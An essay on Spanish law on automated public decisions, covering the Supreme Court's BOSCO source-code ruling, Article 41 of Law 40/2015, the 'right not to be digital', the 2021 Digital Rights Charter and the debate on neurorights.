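Article 41 of Spain's Law 40/2015 defines automated administrative action as any act that a public body carries out entirely by electronic means, within an administrative procedure, without the direct involvement of a public employee. The definition is wider than Article 22 of the GDPR. It covers an automatic receipt for a form as well as the refusal of a benefit, and it applies whether or not the software uses AI.

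Before a public body automates an act, Article 41 requires it to establish which office is responsible for the specifications, programming, maintenance, supervision and quality control and, where appropriate, for auditing the system and its source code. It must also name the office answerable for any challenge, so that citizens know whom to sue, but these duties do not include explaining to them how the program works. Juan Pedro Quintana Carretero, the Supreme Court judge who drafted the BOSCO judgment, complains of this gap in *Transparencia y derecho de acceso a la información pública*. He writes that public bodies multiplied such systems in a "worrying regulatory vacuum", without publishing their features or allowing independent audits.

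### BOSCO

The *bono social* is a discount on the electricity bills of people the law classes as vulnerable consumers. They apply to their electricity supplier, which enters their details in BOSCO, a program that the ministry responsible for energy put into service in November 2017. BOSCO checks the conditions and returns one of three results: the applicant meets them, does not meet them, or cannot be checked. The supplier must follow the result. It does not see the personal data behind the result, which is sensible, but it also cannot explain a refusal.

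Civio, a Spanish foundation that monitors public institutions, said the program was turning down widows who qualified and asking large families for a form of consent the rules did not require. In 2018 it requested the technical specification, the test results and the source code. The Transparency Council, which rules on requests for public information, granted everything but the code. Two courts upheld that refusal, relying on the state's copyright and on a warning from government experts that attackers could study the code for weaknesses and reach records on disability or gender violence.

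In *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), Spain's Supreme Court overturned both rulings and ordered the state to give Civio the code. It accepted that the state held copyright in BOSCO. But copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their costs, and the state had written this program to perform a legal duty, not to compete in a market. A confidentiality undertaking or a ban on reuse could deal with any remaining risk.

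The experts had testified that revealing source code makes the security weaknesses of any program more serious. The Court counted this against the state, because accepting an objection that applies to every program would rule out all access to source code. It added that outside scrutiny can also reveal weaknesses early, and that the government had itself published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app.

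The state's lawyers had also argued that BOSCO was only a tool, and that anyone wrongly refused could challenge the refusal itself. The Tribunal Supremo answered that the reasons for an automated decision lie in the parameters of the code, and that the duty to give reasons applies to automated acts too. BOSCO gave no reasons when it found that someone did not qualify. An error in such a program, such as misapplying the rule on widows, would also be repeated across the country rather than confined to one official's office. A description of what the program was supposed to do was therefore not enough, because only the code could show whether the programmers had translated the law correctly.

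The Court noted that in November 2024 the AEPD had classified BOSCO as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The reasoning resembles SCHUFA, since in both cases a company passes on a result that someone else's software has in effect already determined. National law can authorise such a decision, but only with suitable safeguards, and a right to complain to the consumer office is a weak safeguard if the applicant does not know what to complain about.

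The Bosco judgment most immediately benefits organisations that can read code. Wisner Glusko's *The Impact of the Bosco Case* calls it a turning point, and Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* describes it as a key precedent for citizens' access to the inner workings of public systems. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment is more useful to a widow whom the program has turned down, because she needs to know why she was refused. The two rulings serve different purposes, although they look contradictory because one court found an explanation insufficient without the code and the other found a formula insufficient as an explanation. Access to the code lets an auditor check whether the program follows the law, while an explanation of the decision lets an applicant check whether the result fits her circumstances.

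The right that Civio won also ranks below data protection. The Supreme Court described access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce directly, but it cited earlier case law holding that such access is not a fundamental right in the Spanish Constitution.

### Is the program a regulation?

The Court rejected the idea that BOSCO was itself an administrative act or a regulation. Juli Ponce Solé, a professor of administrative law in Barcelona, disagrees. According to Quintana Carretero, he holds that some algorithms are regulations, namely those that develop a law by translating it into machine-readable form, because they will govern countless future cases. On this view, the state would have to publish such code as it publishes other regulations, and could not claim copyright in it.

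Alejandro Huergo Lora, another administrative lawyer, defended the lower courts' rulings in 2024, before the Supreme Court overturned them. In his view, the program adds nothing to the law, because if it departs from the decree on the electricity subsidy, the refusal is unlawful, and a judge can establish that from the decree and the applicant's papers. This is correct for anyone who sues, but it is less convincing for a discount on an electricity bill, because few people will go to court over one, and those wrongly refused may never learn of the mistake.

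### Discretionary decisions

BOSCO applies fixed rules. Once the applicant's income and family situation are known, the law allows only one answer. Huergo Lora, in *El uso de algoritmos y su impacto en los datos personales*, distinguishes automation from AI and from predictions based on data, and BOSCO is simple automation. Public bodies also make discretionary decisions, such as which of two good projects should receive a grant, where the law allows them to choose between several answers. Article 41 does not specify whether software may make that choice.

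Ponce Solé argues for a "reserve of humanity", under which people would keep making certain decisions, above all discretionary ones. He argues that good judgement requires empathy and a kind of reasoning that machines lack. Some legislation sets similar limits. A Catalan law of 2010 allows automation only for acts that a program can base on objective criteria, and German law excludes fully automated administrative acts wherever the authority has discretion.

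Quintana Carretero shares the premise, writing that only humans can reason from lived experience to a probable conclusion. But he sets a different condition for public bodies, which may not use "black box" systems, whose workings nobody can follow, to decide on citizens' rights unless they can effectively explain the results. Source code would not be enough, since a neural network's code does not show why it reached a particular answer. He also admits that requiring publication of the code could deter some qualified suppliers from working with the state. Where access to the code is not feasible, he would require other means of transparency, and he suggests that AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, could check public algorithms. Its statute lets it issue binding reports on whether a public body may go on using an AI system, although a program as simple as BOSCO may not count as AI under the AI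 Act.

His test would let a public body automate a discretionary decision if it could explain the result, and Ponce Solé's would not. Responsibility is a better argument for a human reserve than the claim about what machines cannot do, which has to be defended again with each new generation of AI. An official who chooses between two grant applications can be questioned about the choice and can change her mind after hearing from the unsuccessful applicant. If the public body instead fixed the criteria in advance, published them and had a program apply them to everyone, the process would be more equal, and often fairer. But whoever wrote the criteria would then hold the discretion, and an applicant whose case they had not foreseen would have nobody to persuade.

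## The right not to be digital and Spain's Digital Rights Charter

In Spain, more and more people can reach an official only through a website. In his 2018 lecture, Piñar Mañas proposed a right to resist this, which he called the right not to be digital. He derived it from the grammar of "digital person", in which "digital" only qualifies the noun "person". On this view, lawmakers should first recognise all rights as belonging to human beings as such, and only then add the ones that people need online.

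Piñar wanted people who choose to stay outside technical innovation to benefit from it anyway, at least in their dealings with public authorities, so the right he had in mind went beyond being left alone. On this view, a health service that uses software to shorten its waiting lists would have to shorten them for patients without a smartphone too. He gave privacy as the main reason for staying out, and thought nobody should have to become a database to live in a city.

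His "at least" leaves open what private companies owe people who are offline. Sánchez Lamelas (2023) lists banking, job hunting and medical test results among the services often available mainly or only through digital channels. Early in the lecture, Piñar had asked whether people without a smartphone would one day count as second-class citizens, "phoneless" as others are homeless. Spain already had almost 52 million mobile lines for some 46.5 million inhabitants.

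### From a right to a duty

Piñar's example was a change in the law on dealing with public bodies. Law 11/2007 gave citizens the right to deal with them electronically. Law 39/2015 replaced it, and its Article 14 makes this compulsory for some people and organisations at every step of a procedure. The duty applies to companies and other legal persons, to members of professions with compulsory registration, such as lawyers, to public employees in matters concerning their job, and to anyone representing someone who has the duty.

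The two laws differ less sharply than he suggested. Law 11/2007 already let public bodies impose electronic communication by regulation on companies and on groups of people with assured access to the technology. Law 39/2015 still lets most individuals choose between paper and electronic communication. The change in 2015 was that parliament itself imposed the duty to communicate electronically, and imposed it on whole categories of people.

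There is a good case for the duty. A public body that keeps a paper system alongside an electronic one pays for both, and its staff have to scan whatever arrives on paper. An electronic registry is open at all hours and gives a receipt with the exact time. According to the preamble to Law 39/2015, paperless administration also saves money for citizens and companies and strengthens their guarantees. A notary's office or a company with an accountant loses little by complying.

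Palomares Herrera, who studied the town hall of Jaén, weighs these gains in efficiency and quality against the case for keeping some services in person. Piñar does not dispute the gains. González Ríos (2023) cites Piñar's definition of electronic administration as the use of information technology to improve public services. By that definition, an online procedure that shuts out some of its users has partly failed, even if it is more efficient.

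Article 12 of Law 39/2015 requires public bodies to guarantee that people can deal with them electronically. Piñar found this insufficient because it guarantees only the digital route. The guarantee cannot justify making that route compulsory, since it gives no alternative to people who want one.

The article also entitles people to an official's help with the electronic procedure, but only if they are not obliged to use it, as *La obligación de relacionarse electrónicamente con la Administración y sus escasas garantías* points out. The legislator presumably assumed that those under the obligation would not need help. That is reasonable for a bank, but the obligation also covers legal persons such as a village cultural association run by three pensioners, who may well need it.

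If someone required to file electronically hands in a paper application, the office tells them to file it again electronically. Only the later date counts, and the deadline may have passed by then. An electronic notice that nobody opens within ten days is treated as refused. The Constitutional Court softened this rule in 2022, in a case about a company that had not opened its notices in tax-penalty proceedings. It held that the tax agency should have tried another way to reach the company once it saw that its messages were not getting through.

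Companies fit Piñar's argument poorly, because it starts from the human being, and a limited company has no personality to develop and no private life to keep offline. The argument works much better for individuals. Public bodies may extend the duty to them by regulation under Article 14(3), but must first show that the group in question has access to the necessary electronic means. Sánchez Lamelas examines this requirement in light of the Supreme Court's judgment 635/2021.

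The clearest test so far came in July 2023, when the Supreme Court struck down a ministerial order that had made everyone file their income tax return electronically. The court held that the law gave taxpayers a right to use electronic means, and that the ministry could not turn this into a general duty without establishing who was able to comply. This is close to Piñar's distinction between a right and a duty. But that December the government issued a decree-law that let the ministry require electronic filing, provided the tax agency gives personal help to those who need it. A later law can remove a right that rests only on an ordinary statute, and Piñar did not say which article of the Constitution would protect the right he proposed.

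### Internet access and inclusion by design

Piñar also supports a right of access to the internet on equal terms. Although he said the lecture was not the moment to settle whether access should be a right, he described it as a new right on which others increasingly depend, such as education, freedom of expression, free movement and access to justice. He added that people were coming to need to be able to go online to have a normal personal life.

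Both rights protect a choice, although they look opposed. A farmer with no broadband and a lawyer who must file online both lack that choice. Piñar said that having a right to the tools for being digital is very different from having an obligation to be digital. The tension between the two rights is practical, because as people exercise more of their rights through the internet, fewer use the counter and it costs more to offer the same services there.

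For people with disabilities he proposed a principle of "inclusion by design and by default". Designers of any innovation that could affect these people's quality of life would have to make sure from the outset that it excludes none of them, and choose the most inclusive solution available. He also suggested "a sort of" inclusion impact assessment. For example, before buying touch screens to replace its front desk, a town hall would have to ask how a blind resident would use them. The principle's wording resembles "data protection by design and by default", which the GDPR requires of anyone who handles personal data.

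Spanish and EU law now require public websites and many consumer products and services to meet accessibility standards, unless compliance would be a disproportionate burden. Piñar's principle is stricter, because a product could meet the standard and still not be the most inclusive option. He mentioned no exception for cost and did not say who would carry out the assessment or what would happen after a bad result. The principle also covers only disability, so a healthy 80-year-old who has never used a computer would have to rely on the right not to be digital.

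### From the working group to the Charter

In 2017 the minister for energy, tourism and the digital agenda set up a working group on citizens' digital rights. Piñar and his colleague José Torregrosa took part for CEU San Pablo. The group had to assess how well the law protected people online and whether people needed new rights. It held a public discussion in Madrid on 30 May 2017. In February 2018 Piñar told an audience that he would welcome a new framework of digital rights, and he pointed to Brazil's 2014 law on the internet and France's 2016 law on the "digital republic" as models worth studying.

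The first Spanish catalogue of digital rights came that December as Title X (Articles 79 to 97) of the LOPDGDD, and includes a right of universal access to the internet. Piñar's part in it is uncertain, and no known source credits the digital rights to him. His section of the codification commission prepared the first draft of the data-protection law, but Cotino Hueso (2024), in *La Carta de Derechos Digitales*, writes that the digital rights were added halfway through the legislative process.

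Lorenzo Cotino Hueso, then a professor in Valencia and now head of the AEPD, thinks the legislators acted too hastily. He argues that a constitution can declare a right and leave the courts to develop it, but a statute has to set out what people can demand and from whom. In his view, merely stating a right to internet access is of little use, and the rules on surveillance at work have caused almost more problems than existed before.

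In the summer of 2020 the secretary of state for digitalisation and AI launched work on a broader text. The bar council (CGAE) responded to an early consultation with *Consulta pública para la elaboración de una Carta de Derechos Digitales* (2020), in which it treated Title X as a first attempt and asked for independent bodies that could enforce digital rights quickly. Piñar was the council's data-protection officer in 2018, but the submission does not name him. A public consultation on the draft ran until December and drew more than 250 contributions, according to Cotino Hueso.

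The government presented the Charter in July 2021. The closing pages of Gobierno de España's *Carta Derechos Digitales* (2021) list the people who worked on it. Tomás de la Quadra-Salcedo, with whom Piñar had edited *Sociedad digital y derecho*, coordinated the group. Five rapporteurs worked under him, and Piñar was one of twelve further experts, alongside the philosopher Carissa Véliz and the activist Simona Levi. According to a footnote, the members did not reach consensus on every point and do not necessarily share all the proposals. No clause can therefore be taken as Piñar's own opinion without separate evidence, even if it resembles his lecture.

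### The Charter's clauses beside his proposals

The Charter's resemblance to Piñar's work begins in the preamble, which states that the person and human dignity are the only source of rights and that technology does not create new ones. This is close to Piñar's point about the noun and the adjective, but many Spanish public lawyers would have written much the same.

The clause closest to the right not to be digital is XVIII.4, on public administration. It provides for alternatives "in the physical world", on equal terms, for people who cannot or do not want to use digital means. Including people who do not want to is a real concession, because the efficiency argument for digital-only services is strongest against them. But the clause covers only people who have no duty to use digital means. Piñar objected to that duty, and a legislator who wants to end in-person service can do so by extending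 it to more people. Clause XXIII, on health, has no such exception and lets patients choose to see someone in person.

The clause is weaker than Title X on internet access. Under it, the authorities "will promote" access for everyone, within the existing rules on universal telephone and broadband service. Clause XI similarly promotes accessibility for people with disabilities, but it doesn't include Piñar's requirement to choose the most inclusive solution. Clause XVIII.7 calls for an impact assessment when public bodies design algorithms for automated or partly automated decisions. That assessment covers everyone's digital rights, whereas Piñar's would apply to any kind of innovation but cover only its effect on people with disabilities.

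Clause V allows profiling only where current law does, and requires whoever does it to explain its purpose and the right to object separately from other information. This does little about the danger Piñar described, that agreeable suggestions could shape someone's personality from outside. Clause II forbids others to control or manipulate a person's identity, but only "against the person's will", and the internet user Piñar described is content. Two less prominent clauses come closer to addressing this danger. Clause XV would let people object to profiling in the selection of news and opinions where it could affect their freedom of thought or belief. Clause X rules out profiling that aims to manipulate children, including for advertising.

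Clause XXV, on AI in general, requires systems to be transparent, auditable and under human supervision, and lets people challenge automated decisions that affect them. Clause XVIII.6 sets more precise rules for public bodies. Citizens should be able to learn what data a system used, its margin of error and whether its result decided the case, and should receive reasons in ordinary language. They can also ask why an official departed from the system's proposal. Discretionary decisions remain with people unless legislation provides otherwise. In 2018, Piñar had left open how the law should treat decisions made with AI and had proposed none of these rules.

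He had no proposal on neurotechnology either, though he said that people would one day communicate by thought through their phones. Under clause XXVI, the law "may" regulate devices that read or influence the brain, to protect people's control over their identity, their freedom to decide and the confidentiality of their brain data. It may also regulate the use of such devices to enhance healthy minds. Cotino Hueso sees the influence of Rafael Yuste, the neurobiologist who leads the international campaign for neurorights, in this clause.

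### Whether a non-binding charter adds anything

The government stated in the preamble that the Charter has no legal force, so nobody can win a case on it alone. Cotino Hueso thinks this should have freed its drafters to be bold, and that they could have written a wish list. Instead, he struggles to find anything in the text that statutes or judgments had not already settled.

A comparison of drafts supports him on data protection, since neither version of the clause gives anyone a new right. The clause in the government's consultation draft, *Documento para consulta pública Carta Derechos Digitales* (2020), repeated Article 8 of the EU Charter almost word for word. The final clause refers to the GDPR and the LOPDGDD instead.

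The case for the Charter is that scattered rules are hard to use. Moisés Barrio Andrés, one of its five rapporteurs, defended it in a lecture to Madrid's notaries. In *La Carta de derechos digitales de España*, Barrio Andrés (2022) uses "digital rights" as an umbrella term for both fundamental rights and rights that rest on ordinary statutes. He had argued in 2021 that such rights provide legal certainty. A single list helps people find their rights, but a non-binding text is unlikely to provide certainty, and mixing the two kinds of right can mislead readers about which ones parliament could easily repeal. Barrio Andrés has also proposed a specialised agency or court for digital rights, which would provide more certainty than the list.

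Cotino Hueso accepts that bringing the rights together in 28 clauses has value, and he exempts clause XVIII from most of his criticism. He is right to exempt it, because the clause promises everyone help with electronic procedures, including the people to whom Law 39/2015 denies that help.

The Charter's effects since 2021 have been indirect. Under Article 23 of Spain's 2022 equal-treatment law, which cites the Charter, public bodies are to favour algorithms that minimise bias, but only "where technically feasible". Cotino Hueso has no doubt that the Charter influenced the EU's declaration on digital rights and principles and the Ibero-American charter of 2023, neither of which is binding. Clause XXVIII commits the government to making the Charter effective. BOE's *Resolución de 29 de mayo de 2024* (2024) contains an agreement between the public body Red.es and twenty organisations, including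 CEU San Pablo, to set up an observatory of digital rights and propose measures, including legislation. The state was thus still looking for ways to apply the Charter in 2024, and the duty in Article 14 of Law 39/2015 remained in place.

### The neurorights project

Two months after the government presented the Charter, Piñar began leading a research project on one of its newest subjects. The project ran from 1 September 2021 to 31 August 2025 on a €52,635 grant from the Ministry of Science. According to Universidad CEU San Pablo's *Identidad digital, derechos fundamentales y neuroderechos*, it examined how digital change affects fundamental rights and what new legal and ethical problems AI and neurotechnology raise. The team held seminars every six months in cities including Lisbon and Athens, and four international congresses on the ethical regulation of AI, the protection of children online,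 and neurorights as new fundamental rights.

The project's results include 3 books, 32 book chapters and 30 journal articles, according to the university. The university gives no titles and reports no findings beyond a general approach based on defending fundamental rights, so its claim that the project contributed "decisively" to the European debate is hard to check. *Neuroderechos y Derecho de la persona*, a 2023 article from the same university, treats neurorights as a new branch of law and comments on Chile's proposal, but no evidence links it to the grant. No statement by Piñar was found on whether neurorights should be separate rights.

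Miranda Gonçalves (2025), in *La batalla legal de los neuroderechos*, raises the main question in the debate, whether neurorights are new human rights or a new reading of established ones. Plá Herrero (2025), in *Neuroderechos*, starts from the premise that technology can already reveal thoughts and interfere with how people think and act. That overstates what a consumer headset can do, though laboratory systems have reconstructed words from the brain activity of people who cooperated. Even if the premise were entirely correct, it would show only that the mind needs protection, which existing rights may already provide. The EU Charter protects mental as well as physical integrity in Article 3 and freedom of thought in Article 10. Signals from an identifiable person's brain are also personal data under the GDPR.

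The best-known case comes from Chile, which amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity. As Cotino Hueso recounts, its Supreme Court ruled in August 2023 against Emotiv, which sells headsets that record brain signals. The court ordered the company to delete a user's data that it had stored without adequate security or informed consent. Advocates treat the judgment as a victory for neurorights, but a Spanish user could request the same deletion under the GDPR and complain to the AEPD if the company refused.

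Advocates of a right not to be digital could make a better argument from the history of data protection, which the Constitutional Court separated from the right to privacy in 2000. To follow that precedent, they would need to identify a harm that existing rights do not cover, just as the right to privacy had not covered the use of personal information that was not secret.

Enhancement is the most plausible candidate. Suppose a device improved memory and some applicants to the judiciary used it to prepare for Spain's long entrance examination. They would have consented, and nobody would have read or misused their brain data. The complaint would come from applicants who could not afford the device, and neither data protection nor freedom of thought would help them. They might appeal to the constitutional right of equal access to public office, but a separate right over one's own mind would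 not help them either.
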